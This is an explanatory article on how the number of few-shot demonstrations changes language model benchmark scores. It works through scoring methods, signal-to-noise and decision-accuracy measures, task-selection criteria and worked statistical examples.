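# How the number of few-shot examples changes what a language model benchmark can measure

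## How a few-shot benchmark score is produced

A language model benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, and a model's score is usually the percentage it gets right. In few-shot evaluation, the evaluator puts a few solved examples of the task, called demonstrations, into the prompt (the text the model receives) before the question being scored. The number of demonstrations is the shot count, so a prompt with none is zero-shot and a prompt with one is one-shot. The same model can get quite different scores on the same questions at different shot counts. The shot count can also determine whether the benchmark can distinguish a better model from a worse one, which matters more to developers who use benchmarks to choose between models.

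Much of the evidence concerns base models. A language model computes, for any stretch of text, a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. A base model has been trained only to make this prediction, before any of the tuning that turns it into an assistant. Given a question, it continues the text, which could plausibly mean answering the question or writing another exam question.

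### One question at three shot counts

ARC is a dataset of real grade-school science questions, divided into ARC-Easy and the harder ARC-Challenge. One question is about which skin surface will produce the most heat when George rubs his hands to warm them. The answer is dry palms. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for running such tests, includes this question along with a complete five-shot prompt. The table gives a shortened version, with the questions reordered so that George's comes last.

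| Shot count | Text the model receives |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot | Question: George rubs his hands to warm them. Which skin surface makes the most heat? Answer: |
| One-shot | Question: Why do magnets usually stick to a refrigerator door? Answer: The door contains iron. Question: George rubs his hands to warm them. Which skin surface makes the most heat? Answer: |
| Five-shot | Question: Why do magnets usually stick to a refrigerator door? Answer: The door contains iron. Question: What most likely caused a fold in layers of sedimentary rock? Answer: converging crustal plates. Question: How do scientists now explain the extinctions at the end of the Mesozoic era? Answer: dust from an asteroid impact blocked the sunlight. Question: Which trait does a dog not inherit from its parents? Answer: the size of its appetite. Question: A current pushes a boat north, wind fills its sails, and it travels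 northeast. Which way does the wind push? Answer: east. Question: George rubs his hands to warm them. Which skin surface makes the most heat? Answer: |

Adding the five demonstrations changes only the text before George's question. The model's weights stay the same, and its task is still to continue the text after the last "Answer:". The demonstrations show that the subject is school science and that a short answer follows each question, written as a phrase rather than a letter or an essay. They contain nothing about friction or skin. In-context learning is any use a model makes of such material without a change to its weights. The effect lasts for one prompt, so the evaluator builds a new prompt for the next test question and supplies demonstrations again.

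A demonstration set is a particular choice of demonstrations in a particular order. Researchers choose these sets in different ways. Gu and colleagues hand-picked five demonstrations from each task's training questions and kept them fixed. "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", which made few-shot testing popular, drew demonstrations at random for every test question.

### Why base models were given demonstrations

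*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model. Before then, developers usually fine-tuned a model by continuing its training on labelled examples of one task, typically thousands or more, and then tested it on that task. Brown and colleagues objected that every new task needed its own dataset. They also worried that a large model tuned on a narrow dataset can exploit accidental patterns in it, so that its benchmark score exaggerates its ability. They pointed out that people can often do a new language task after one instruction or a couple of examples.

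"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" tested GPT-3 under three conditions without updating its weights. The zero-shot prompt contained a plain-language instruction and no demonstrations. The one-shot prompt added a single demonstration, which the paper considered closest to how people explain some tasks to each other. The few-shot prompt contained as many demonstrations as fitted into GPT-3's 2,048-token context window, typically 10 to 100. The zero-, one- and few-shot comparison in later work comes from this design, though a modern "zero-shot" prompt may also omit the instruction, as in the table above.

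Brown and colleagues noted that the zero-shot condition could be "unfairly hard". For example, someone asked to make a table of world records for the 200-metre dash would not know which columns to include, however much they knew about sprinting. Their clearest benchmark case is LAMBADA, in which the model must supply the last word of a passage. The passage alone does not indicate that exactly one word should follow, so a model gives some of its probability to words that continue the sentence without ending it. Demonstrations with a blank and a one-word answer can remove this ambiguity. A low zero-shot score may therefore come from an unclear format as much as from missing knowledge.

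It became customary to give base models five examples for MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and eight for GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Lambert's lecture *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* also explains these counts by saying that the examples give the base model a pattern to continue.

### Scoring without generating text

A base model can take a multiple-choice test without writing a word. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, describe the procedure as their widely used testing software carries it out. The program appends one candidate answer, say "dry palms", to the prompt and passes the whole text through the model once. At each position the model outputs a probability for every possible next token. The program can then look up the probability of "dry" after the prompt,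 and of "palms" after the prompt plus "dry" (treating each word as one token, for simplicity). Multiplied together, these give the probability of the answer. In practice the program adds logarithms, which comes to the same thing:

log P(y | x) = Σ log p(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt and y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of a candidate answer. The program computes this value for every candidate and records the candidate with the highest value as the model's answer. Accuracy is the share of questions for which the recorded answer is correct. The method uses no random sampling.

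There are two common ways to decide what the candidates are.

| | Cloze formulation | Multiple-choice formulation |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | George's question, then "Answer:" | George's question, then the options A. dry palms, B. wet palms, C. palms covered in oil, D. palms covered in lotion, then "Answer:" |
| Candidates the program compares | the four answer texts | the letters A, B, C and D |
| Correct candidate | dry palms | A |
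| Ending of each demonstration | the text of its answer | the letter of its answer |

The cloze formulation resembles a base model's training task, since a phrase that answers the question is an ordinary continuation of it. But the options never appear together in the prompt, so a choice such as "none of the above" makes no sense. The multiple-choice formulation looks like a human exam and handles such options, but it also requires the model to connect an option's content with its letter.

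Many base models lack that skill. Gu and colleagues report that Falcon-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, scored 80.6% on ARC-Easy in the cloze formulation and 25.3% in the multiple-choice formulation, with five demonstrations in the prompt each time. Even with those demonstrations, its multiple-choice score was about what random guessing would give, although its cloze score on the same questions shows that it knows some school science. Biderman and colleagues found a similar gap in GPT-NeoX-20B, which scored 72.4% and 26.5%. With stronger models the order reverses. Llama 3 70B scored 93.7% on ARC-Challenge in the multiple-choice formulation and only 69.0% in the cloze formulation. A shot count is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the formulation.

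Evaluators using the cloze formulation must also decide how to compare answers of different lengths. If a model gave every token in every answer a probability of one half, "dry palms" would get 0.25 and the four-word "palms covered in lotion" 0.0625, so the shorter answer would win because it is short. Evaluators correct for this by dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens or characters in the answer. Another correction divides the answer's probability by its probability after "Answer:" with no question before it, which also compensates for answers that use rare phrases. In tests by Gu and colleagues on OpenBookQA, another set of four-option science questions, the small model Pythia-1B scored 20.2% without any correction and 40.4% with this last one. The multiple-choice formulation avoids the problem because its candidates are all single letters.

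### Generated answers

Alternatively, the model can write out a response. A program then searches the text for an answer, often with a pattern such as "the answer is" followed by a letter, and compares it with the answer key. This method is closer to how people use models, and it works with commercial services that do not reveal token probabilities. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes it as the standard method for tuned models, while probability comparison remains more common for base models.

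Extraction can also introduce errors. If a model answers George's question with a correct sentence about friction and dry skin, but the program searches for a capital letter, the answer counts as wrong. Biderman and colleagues warn that without the extraction code or the raw outputs, nobody can tell how much of a score reflects following the format and how much reflects correct answers. Lambert, citing a survey of prompting techniques, says a format mismatch can lower a model's score from 60% to near zero. Demonstrations also show the model the layout that the extraction program requires, so some of the gain from adding them to a generated-answer task may come from more answers being extractable.

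### Chance level and centred accuracy

The chance level is the score expected from random guessing, which is 25% with four options and 50% with two. *DecisionPivot* (2026), a benchmark built from groups of related questions, counts a group as correct only if every answer in it is correct, so the chance of guessing a group right is the product of the chances of guessing each of its questions right. For a pair of yes-or-no questions, that is a half times a half, or 25%.

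Because chance levels differ, raw accuracies from different tasks do not compare well. Centred accuracy puts them on one scale. For raw accuracy a and chance level c, both written as fractions, it is

(a − c) / (1 − c)

which gives 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect score. Take Falcon-7B's 80.6% on ARC-Easy, where nearly all questions have four options. The calculation is (0.806 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.556 / 0.75, or about 0.74. The same model scored 79.0% on PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge with two options per question. The raw scores look alike, but the centred accuracy on PIQA is only 0.58, since guessing alone would have earned 50%. Scores below chance come out negative.

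Centring only shifts and stretches the scale, so it cannot change the order of models on a single task. It matters when developers average scores over many tasks. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024), a project for comparing training datasets, uses centring for its CORE score, an average over 22 tasks chosen because their results fluctuate little even for small models.

### Why developers score small models and checkpoints

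Most of these scores are used not to advertise a finished model but to make decisions before or during an expensive training run, such as which text to train on and with what settings. To decide with less computation, developers can train small models on the rival options and compare their scores. In the DataComp-LM project, training the smallest model, with 412 million parameters, takes about 26 hours on an H100 (a processor widely used for AI training). A model with 6.9 billion parameters takes 3,700 hours, or 7,300 with twice the training text. Trying out ten datasets therefore takes about 260 hours at the small size and 37,000 at the larger one.

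Small models are a useful substitute for large ones only if their scores agree with those of large models. Li and colleagues checked this with ten methods of preparing data. The correlation with scores at 6.9 billion parameters was r = 0.838 for models with 412 million parameters and r = 0.982 for models with 2.8 billion. Ten methods is a small sample, but the result supports using small models at least for a first selection. *Simply Stabilizing the Loop via Fully Looped Transformer* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also uses small models, comparing designs at 127 and 318 million parameters with CORE among its measures.

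Developers also save copies of a model's weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. They score these checkpoints to check whether training is going as expected. According to Lambert, they also rely on benchmark scores when choosing which checkpoint to release.

A test can compare models only if it gives different scores to models of different quality, and many tests do not do this for small models. Gu and colleagues ran three models of about one billion parameters on ARC-Easy with five demonstrations. In the multiple-choice formulation, Pythia-1B scored 24.0%, TinyLlama-1.1B 24.3% and OLMo-1B 25.4%, all within about a point of chance. In the cloze formulation, the same models scored 63.4%, 69.5% and 68.3%. With a standard error of about 1.5 points on each score, the cloze results indicate that Pythia-1B is worse than the other two, but not which of those two is better. The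 multiple-choice results do not distinguish any of the three.

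## What makes a task useful: signal, noise and steady improvement

The six-point spread between small models on the cloze version of ARC-Easy is useful only if the scores are stable. If one model's score can move by six points between neighbouring checkpoints, a six-point gap between two models means little. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) gives formulas for the spread between models and the variation between checkpoints, and tests how well the two together predict good decisions.

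### Signal and noise

Signal is the largest gap between any two models' scores on a task, divided by the mean score of all the models compared:

signal = max |mⱼ − mₖ| / m̄

The models should have been trained with similar amounts of compute, because otherwise the gap between their scores would mostly reflect that difference. For example, they might be the same size and differ only in their training text.

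Noise concerns a single training run. It is the standard deviation of the scores of the run's last n checkpoints, divided by their mean:

noise = √[Σ(mᵢ − m̄)² / (n − 1)] / m̄

A model changes little over these last checkpoints, so most of the movement in its score doesn't reflect a change in ability. The movement can still matter. In one-billion-parameter runs, Heineman and colleagues saw ARC Challenge scores span 1.7 points over the final 30 checkpoints. The signal-to-noise ratio divides signal by noise, so a ratio of 10 means roughly that the gap between the best and worst models' scores is ten times the standard deviation across checkpoints.

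Training the same model again from different random starting weights, or with the text in a different order, also changes its score, but measuring this takes many full training runs. To see whether checkpoint noise could stand in for it, Heineman and colleagues trained ten models with different starting weights and ten with different data orders. Tasks that were noisy between checkpoints were generally noisy between runs as well, with an R² of 0.82 for starting weights and 0.86 for data order. (R² is the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line fit on another accounts for, so 1 is a perfect fit.)

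This noise is separate from sampling error, which comes from having a limited number of questions. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten seven-billion-parameter models that differed only in their starting weights. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short passage, the models' scores had a standard deviation of 0.21 points. The standard error implied by the number of questions was more than twice that, about 0.47. The ten models answered the same questions, so an unusually easy set would have raised all their scores together without changing the gaps much. Heineman and colleagues found the opposite pattern on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, which has a small sampling error but a lot of checkpoint noise.

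Their formula also does not account for the prompt. Heineman and colleagues gave demonstrations for every task but did not compare shot counts, so their results cannot show which count gives the best signal-to-noise ratio. Checkpoint noise also excludes variation from swapping one set of demonstrations for another. An evaluator who always uses the same five demonstrations could measure very little noise and still get a different ranking with five others.

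### A higher score from a less useful task

We can apply these definitions to a hypothetical case in which five models are trained on different text with the same amount of compute. Each model takes the same test twice, first with no demonstrations and then with five.

| | Zero-shot | Five-shot |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of the five models | 40, 42.5, 45, 47.5, 50 | 58, 59, 60, 61, 62 |
| Mean score | 45 | 60 |
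| Standard deviation over final checkpoints | 1 | 1.5 |
| Signal | 10 / 45 = 0.222 | 4 / 60 = 0.067 |
| Noise | 1 / 45 = 0.022 | 1.5 / 60 = 0.025 |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 10 | 2.7 |

Demonstrations help every model. The weakest gains 18 points and the strongest 12, so the gap between them shrinks from 10 points to 4. The scores also become less stable.

Suppose a developer compares one checkpoint from each of two neighbouring models, and the checkpoint scores are independent and normally distributed. The difference between two scores has a standard deviation √2 times that of a single score, which is 1.4 points zero-shot and 2.1 points five-shot. The true gap between the models is 2.5 points zero-shot and 1 point five-shot, so the worse model would score higher about 4% of the time zero-shot and about 32% of the time five-shot. The zero-shot scores are therefore much better for choosing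 between the models, though someone who wants to know how well the models can do the task might reasonably prefer the five-shot scores.

The five-shot test would instead have the higher ratio if all five models scored at chance with the zero-shot prompt and demonstrations revealed real differences between them.

### Testing the ratio on 25 training corpora

The ratio is worth computing only if it predicts whether a task leads to good decisions. Checking this requires knowing which decisions were right, and that means training the larger models too. Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, did so for 25 corpora (collections of training text), at 14 model sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. They counted one corpus as better than another if its one-billion-parameter models scored higher, averaged over three training runs. Decision accuracy is the share of pairs that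 the small models put in the same order:

decision accuracy = pairs ranked alike at both sizes / all pairs

Twenty-five corpora make 300 pairs, and guessing would get half of them right. Ranking the corpora by the average accuracy of 150-million-parameter models on ten tasks in the cloze formulation put about 80% of the pairs in the right order. This measure remains a standard test, and *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) applies it to 25 corpora to judge newer ways of predicting which training data is best.

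Magnusson and colleagues could predict the ranking of corpora on ARC Easy with models that used a hundred-thousandth of the target compute, but their predictions for BoolQ were barely better than guessing until they used checkpoints from the large runs themselves. They attributed the difference to how much scores vary between runs (noise) and between corpora (spread). Some tasks, such as MMLU, are predictable because their scores change little between runs, and others, such as ARC Easy, because their scores differ a lot between corpora.

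Heineman and colleagues tested that explanation. They used the same models, from 60 million to 750 million parameters, to predict the ranking at one billion. For each task, they measured signal from the final scores of the 25 small models and noise from each model's last five checkpoints. The ratio of signal to noise had a correlation of 0.791 with decision accuracy (R² = 0.626), while neither signal nor noise correlated well with it alone.

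In models with 300 million parameters, CommonsenseQA and MMLU had nearly the same signal, 0.056 and 0.054, but CommonsenseQA had a noise of 0.01 and MMLU only 0.004. Heineman and colleagues recalculated decision accuracy 10,000 times, each time drawing the small and large models' scores at random from their last five checkpoints. The results for MMLU varied less, so a decision based on it depends less on which checkpoint a developer evaluates.

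An R² of 0.626 is strong for such a simple measure, but it leaves over a third of the variation unexplained. It is also probably slightly too high, because Heineman and colleagues tried more than 20 measures of spread and kept the one that best predicted decision accuracy on these same models. A table in their appendix lists a lower R² for the same measure, 0.569. The choice among the better measures matters little, since replacing the largest gap between the models' scores with their standard deviation gives 0.566.

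The main test also covered only multiple-choice tasks, and some tasks with generated answers fit the pattern badly. For one-billion-parameter models, the ratio was 27.9 on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, compared with 21.0 on ARC Easy. Yet models with 150 million parameters ranked only 68.3% of pairs correctly on TriviaQA, compared with 93.0% on ARC Easy. A task that separates models clearly at one size may not rank them the same way at a smaller size.

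Decision accuracy also has a weakness, because pairwise measures count every misordered pair equally, however large or small the gap (Viola, 2026, *Ninety-Six Percent Correct*). If the small models put the worst of 25 corpora first and the other 24 in the right order, they misorder only 24 of the 300 pairs. Decision accuracy is then 92%, but a developer who trains on the top-ranked corpus has picked the worst one. Conversely, many mistakes between nearly equal corpora would lower decision accuracy but do almost no harm.

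### The ratio depends on model size

Heineman and colleagues also calculated the ratio for larger models. They measured noise across the last 30 checkpoints of the OLMo 2 models and signal across at least eight other open models trained with similar compute.

| Task | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 13 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 39.8 | 23.9 | 17.8 | 8.2 |
| SocialIQA (everyday social situations) | 8.7 | 5.2 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
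| BoolQ | 4.9 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| Minerva MATH (competition mathematics) | 2.3 | 9.3 | 7.5 | 10.2 |

HellaSwag is less useful for the largest models because they score so similarly. Its signal fell from 0.180 to 0.028, while its noise barely changed. Mathematics problems are less useful for the smallest models, which solve too few of them to give stable scores. Heineman and colleagues write that the most useful tasks at small scales are different from those at large ones. A shot count that works well for a small model may likewise need rechecking for a larger one.

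Developers have used the ratio to discard tasks. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on the successor to OLMo 2, describes a similar calculation using the last 50 checkpoints of the 13-billion-parameter run and ten other models. The developers dropped BoolQ because models tended to switch between predicting the more common answer and the less common one. BoolQ's ratio was 1.2 at that size, so the gap between the best and worst models was hardly larger than the usual movement of one model's score.

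### Measuring steady improvement

A developer watching a single training run has no other models to compare, but can check whether a task's score keeps rising. If it does, the task is monotone in training. Real score curves have dips, so researchers measure how close each curve comes to a steady rise.

Madaan and colleagues use Kendall's rank correlation between a run's scores and a steadily rising sequence. Take five checkpoints with scores of 30, 32, 31, 35 and 36. They form ten pairs, and in nine of them the later checkpoint has the higher score. Kendall's correlation is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total:

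τ = (9 − 1) / 10 = 0.8

τ is 1 for a curve that always rises, −1 for one that always falls, and about 0 for one with no trend. Decision accuracy counts pairs in the same way, so without ties τ = 2 × (decision accuracy) − 1. For example, a decision accuracy of 80% corresponds to a τ of 0.6.

Madaan and colleagues calculated this for their ten models, with 21 checkpoints each. HellaSwag reached 0.99 and PIQA 0.87. COPA, a test of cause and effect, reached only 0.56, although the models' final score on it was 78.8%. COPA has just 100 questions, so a change in one answer moves the score by a percentage point. GSM8K reached 0.74, although the models solved only 4.1% of its problems by the end of training. Rank correlation records only the direction of each change, so a slow climb from zero to 4% can score nearly as high as a climb to 80%.

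### The FineTasks criteria

Before building training datasets in many languages, a team at Hugging Face, which hosts open models and datasets, needed tests for comparing them. *Scaling FineWeb to 1000+ languages* describes how the team chose these tests. The team collected 185 tasks in nine languages, including Arabic, Chinese, Swahili and Telugu, and trained 49 models of 1.5 billion parameters, typically on 30 billion tokens each. It scored checkpoints at regular intervals, zero-shot and without an instruction, using the cloze formulation for multiple-choice tasks. This took 73,000 hours of processor time. The team used four criteria to decide which tasks to keep.

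| Criterion | Measure | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Steady improvement | Spearman correlation between training step and score, averaged over runs | at least 0.5 |
| Low noise | mean score divided by the standard deviation between four models trained with different random seeds | above 20, with exceptions for generated answers |
| Distance from chance | best model's score minus the chance level | clearly above chance |
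| Stable model ordering | Kendall correlation between model rankings at consecutive checkpoints, after the first 15 billion tokens | high, with no fixed number |

Spearman's correlation also compares rankings, but it uses the distance d between each item's two ranks:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

In the five-checkpoint example, the second and third scores are each one rank out of place, so Σd² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. The 0.5 threshold therefore allows a fairly bumpy curve.

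The team kept 96 tasks and named the set FineTasks. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025), in *FineWeb2*, later made the criteria more precise and kept 84 of 197 tasks. They required the best model's final score to exceed chance by at least three times the standard deviation between seeds. They found no reliable threshold for stable ordering, so they reported how stable the ordering was but did not use it to reject tasks.

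The signal-to-noise ratio in FineTasks has the mean score as its numerator, whereas the ratio Heineman and colleagues use has the spread between models. If the deviations in the invented example were deviations between seeds, the FineTasks ratio would be 45 for the zero-shot test and 40 for the five-shot test. Both are well above the threshold of 20, but they don't show that one test separates the models far better than the other. Raising every model's score by the same amount increases this ratio without making the models easier to tell apart. Madaan and colleagues use a similar ratio and got 52 for the standard version of MMLU, on which their models were still at chance level.

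The same problem appears among the accepted tasks. In Arabic, Penedo and colleagues report a better FineTasks ratio for Belebele, a reading test, than for a translation of HellaSwag (58 versus 43), but Belebele was a much worse guide to which dataset was ahead. The correlation between consecutive model rankings was 0.13 for Belebele and 0.97 for HellaSwag. Leaving ties aside, only about 57% of model pairs kept their order from one checkpoint to the next on Belebele, compared with over 98% on HellaSwag.

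A task that passes in one version may fail in another. XNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, was reliable in six languages, but Hugging Face had to try four versions in Chinese before one passed. The successful version was the only one written by native speakers. The team selected tasks only in the zero-shot setting, so FineTasks shows that tasks can be informative without demonstrations, but not whether demonstrations would have helped some of the rejected tasks pass.

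### Rising with training, with size and with shots

A task can be monotone in three senses. It is monotone in training if the score keeps rising as the model trains, in model size if larger models score higher, and in shots if the same model scores higher as the evaluator adds demonstrations.

Yagoubi, Dahou and colleagues (2025), in *NeurIPS 2025 E2LM Competition*, compared models with 0.5, 1 and 3 billion parameters during their first 200 billion tokens of training. A cloze version of MMLU ranked the models by size. Standard MMLU showed no clear order until about 180 billion tokens, when one of the three-billion-parameter models began to outscore the others.

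They also trained a small model once on ordinary web text and once on a mixture with more science, mathematics and code. The two versions scored about the same on HellaSwag, but the second did much better on the cloze version of MMLU. Madaan and colleagues had found HellaSwag scores almost perfectly monotone during training, yet the benchmark gave little help in choosing between these datasets. A benchmark whose scores rise steadily during training may still fail to separate the models a developer wants to compare.

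Shot count is separate again, as two invented tasks show.

| Task and checkpoint | Zero-shot | One-shot | Five-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task A, early | 40 | 36 | 38 |
| Task A, middle | 45 | 41 | 43 |
| Task A, late | 50 | 46 | 48 |
| Task B, early | 30 | 38 | 45 |
| Task B, middle | 31 | 39 | 44 |
| Task B, late | 30 | 38 | 45 |

Task A's score rises steadily during training at every shot count, but adding demonstrations does not steadily raise it. One demonstration lowers the score, and five do not fully restore it. If noise is low, a developer could follow a training run at any of the three shot counts. Task B's score rises with each increase in shots but does not rise steadily during training. Five demonstrations raise its late score from 30 to 45, but the early checkpoint also scores 45 with five, so the extra 15 points do not help a developer see whether training is working.

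## How the shot count decides whether a task separates checkpoints

In 2024, the Mosaic research team at Databricks tested whether scores on 39 real benchmarks rise with training, as they do on Task A but not on Task B. The team ran each benchmark at several shot counts. Some benchmarks passed at every count, some at none, and others at only some counts.

### The Mosaic calibration study

The 39 benchmarks make up the Mosaic Evaluation Gauntlet, which covers language understanding, reading comprehension, symbolic problem solving, world knowledge, common sense and programming. To find out which of them work for small models, the team trained five models with three billion parameters each, on amounts of data ranging from 20 tokens per parameter (60 billion tokens) to 500 (1.5 trillion tokens). Since the models are the same size but differ in how long they trained, comparing them is much like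 comparing checkpoints from one run.

A common estimate of training compute is

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The formula gives about 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOPs (single arithmetic operations) for the shortest run and 2.7 × 10²² for the longest. Databricks reports 2.1 × 10²² and 5.4 × 10²³, about 20 times as much at both ends. *Calibrating the Mosaic Evaluation Gauntlet* (Barton, 2024), a talk by one of the company's researchers, gives a range from 10²¹ to 5 × 10²³, but only the lower end fits the formula. The token ratios are therefore the safer description. The test depends only on the order of the five models, which the discrepancy doesn't affect.

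The plots in Barton's talk cover zero, one, three, five and ten demonstrations. A benchmark did well at a given shot count if its scores ranked the five models from least to most training compute. This test depends on the assumption that more training makes a better model, so any benchmark that ranks the models differently must be at fault. Barton called the assumption controversial but gave a practical reason for it. The company tests changes on small models first, so it needs benchmarks that show when a change has damaged a model's ability to improve with scale.

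Databricks sorted the benchmarks into four groups.

| Group | Behaviour | Examples | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | Ranked the models correctly at every shot count | HellaSwag, WinoGrande, LAMBADA | Kept |
| Shot-dependent | Ranked them correctly at some shot counts only | StrategyQA | Kept, with a default shot count |
| Poorly behaved | Did not rise steadily with training, and sometimes fell | A mathematics test from BIG-bench | Removed |
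| Noise-level | Stayed at chance | MMLU, many mathematics benchmarks | Kept, with a warning |

On many of the robust benchmarks, models scored lowest with no demonstrations and improved with more. LAMBADA, which tests predicting a passage's last word, was an exception. Models did best on it with no demonstrations, and Barton could not explain why. Its scores still ranked the models correctly at every shot count, so it is a real counterpart to Task A, with scores that are monotone in training but not in shots.

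Reading the questions would not have revealed which benchmarks were robust. Barton cites a HellaSwag question about ice fishing, taken from the caption of a particular video, that most people could not answer. The only common features Barton could find among the robust benchmarks were that they were large and mostly collected from existing text rather than generated by a program.

Databricks suggests three possible reasons for the poorly behaved group: one answer is much more common than the others, many questions are near-copies of each other, or experts disagree about the correct answers. Barton adds that a benchmark may have leaked onto the web together with wrong answers from a weaker model, in which case training on more web text could lower the score.

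The effect of unbalanced answers is easiest to see in Modus Tollens, a task in *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023). McKenzie and colleagues collected it through a contest for tasks on which larger models do worse. Each question asks whether a logical conclusion is valid, and the correct answer is always "Yes". In most model families, the small models scored close to 100% and the large ones close to 0%. McKenzie and colleagues point out that a preference for one answer would affect every question, which probably explains the extreme scores.

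Removing the poorly behaved benchmarks made the Gauntlet's overall score less noisy. Databricks kept the noise-level group because it wanted its models to get better at mathematics and MMLU, even though these benchmarks add noise to the average at this size.

### StrategyQA at zero shots and one shot

The main example of a shot-dependent benchmark is the version of StrategyQA in BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks from many contributors. StrategyQA consists of yes-or-no questions that require several unstated steps of reasoning. Scores rose with training compute when the prompt contained no demonstrations, but were negatively correlated with compute when one was added.

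The questions, answer key and model weights were the same in both cases. But a developer who followed a training run with the one-shot version could conclude that training was making the model worse. A developer who used it to choose among the five models would tend to favour the less trained ones. Databricks responded by giving each shot-dependent benchmark a default shot count, chosen for how strongly and steadily scores rose with compute.

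Barton offered little analysis of why the shot count mattered, but suggested that such small models follow instructions poorly and may need either several examples or none. A single example might also bias the model towards that example's answer, or disrupt a format the model could already handle.

Much larger models do not show the same reversal with five demonstrations. HyperAI's *Logical Reasoning On Big Bench Strategyqa*, a table of published results, lists 65.4% for Google's 62-billion-parameter PaLM model and 73.9% for the 540-billion-parameter version. StrategyQA scores can therefore rise with scale when the prompt contains demonstrations. These results do not show what happens to a three-billion-parameter model with one demonstration, because both the size and the shot count differ.

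### How many benchmarks would pass by luck

A benchmark can rank five models correctly by chance. If its scores had nothing to do with training, all 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 possible rankings would be equally likely, and only one is correct. At a single shot count, 39 such benchmarks would produce an average of 39/120, or about 0.3, passes.

Trying five shot counts gives each benchmark five chances. If the results at different counts were independent, the probability of passing at least once would be

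1 − (119/120)⁵ ≈ 0.041

and about 1.6 of the 39 benchmarks would pass somewhere. In practice the same models answer the same questions each time, so the results will tend to agree, and the expected number lies somewhere between 0.3 and 1.6.

Luck probably doesn't explain the robust group. A benchmark unrelated to training would have to rank the checkpoints correctly by chance at all five shot counts. Even if its ranking were the same at every count, only 0.3 of 39 such benchmarks would do this on average. Barton names three benchmarks that ranked the checkpoints correctly at all five.

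The evidence for the shot-dependent group is weaker. A negative correlation is much more likely by chance than a complete reversal, since 49 of the 120 possible rankings have more pairs of models in the wrong order than in the right one. If all 39 benchmarks were unrelated to training and their results at each shot count were independent, about 1.4 of them would be expected to rank the models perfectly at one count and show a negative correlation at another. The true expected number is lower, because some of the 39 clearly do track training and results at different counts tend to agree. Still, one case like StrategyQA among 39 benchmarks would not be surprising even if shot count had no real effect.

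Noise can also make a good benchmark look shot-dependent. Suppose a benchmark's true scores rise with training at every shot count, but noise in the measured scores spoils the perfect ranking 40% of the time. If it is tested at five shot counts and the noise is independent, it would pass at all five with probability 0.6⁵, or 8%, and fail at all five with probability 0.4⁵, or 1%. In the remaining 91% of cases, it would pass at some counts and fail at others, and a researcher would put it in the shot-dependent group.

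Databricks also chose the default shot counts using the same five models in which it found the differences. A second set of training runs, scored with several sets of few-shot examples, would be a much better test of whether StrategyQA separates checkpoints at zero shots but not at one.

Even if the pattern is real, it may not apply to other models. Databricks acknowledges that it tested a limited set of scales and architectures, and that some benchmarks may measure abilities that do not always improve with scale. Such a benchmark would fail the test even if it measured its target ability accurately.

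The models were also trained on anywhere from 60 billion to 1.5 trillion tokens, a 25-fold range that is far wider than in most comparisons developers need to make. A benchmark that separates models at those extremes may not separate two neighbouring checkpoints. It may also fail to separate models trained on different corpora of the same size, as Yagoubi and colleagues found with HellaSwag.

### Floor and ceiling effects

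Shot count can reverse a task's ranking of models, but it can also affect whether the task separates them at all. When every model scores near the bottom of the scale (a floor effect) or near the top (a ceiling effect), the scores don't show differences in ability. Adding demonstrations can raise scores off the floor, but it can also push them up to the ceiling.

As an illustration, suppose a model's probability of answering correctly is

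p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + s))

where a is the model's ability and s is the help it gets from the prompt. Two models have abilities of 0 and 1.

| Help from the prompt (s) | Weaker model | Stronger model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1.8% | 4.7% | 2.9 points |
| 0 | 50.0% | 73.1% | 23.1 points |
| 4 | 98.2% | 99.3% | 1.1 points |

The difference in ability is the same in every row but much easier to measure in the middle row. On a multiple-choice task, the floor is usually chance level rather than zero.

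Chen, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *ICLEval*, a set of tests of in-context learning, provide a real example of a task that jumps from one end to the other. In their format-checking task, the model sees a short record, such as a person's name, age and city, and must name the format it is written in. There are six possible labels, including CSV, YAML and XML, so the chance level is 16.7%. Chen and colleagues tested two versions of Llama 2 at three shot counts. With 120 test questions, their reported accuracies correspond to these numbers of correct answers:

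| Demonstrations | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 19 | 14 | 0.138 |
| 12 | 119 | 117 | 0.983 |
| 24 | 119 | 120 | 0.996 |

None of the three shot counts separates the two models. With six demonstrations, the gap of five questions is about the size of its standard error. With 12, both models are almost perfect, so increasing the number to 24 leaves little room to improve. A shot count between six and 12 might have separated them, but Chen and colleagues did not test one.

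The floor score is slightly below chance because the models were not guessing at random. Chen and colleagues found that most of the models they tested tended to answer "JSON", which is not one of the six labels (the nearest is "JSONL"). They suspect this tendency comes from the training data. The six demonstrations were not enough to overcome it in Llama 2, but 12 were.

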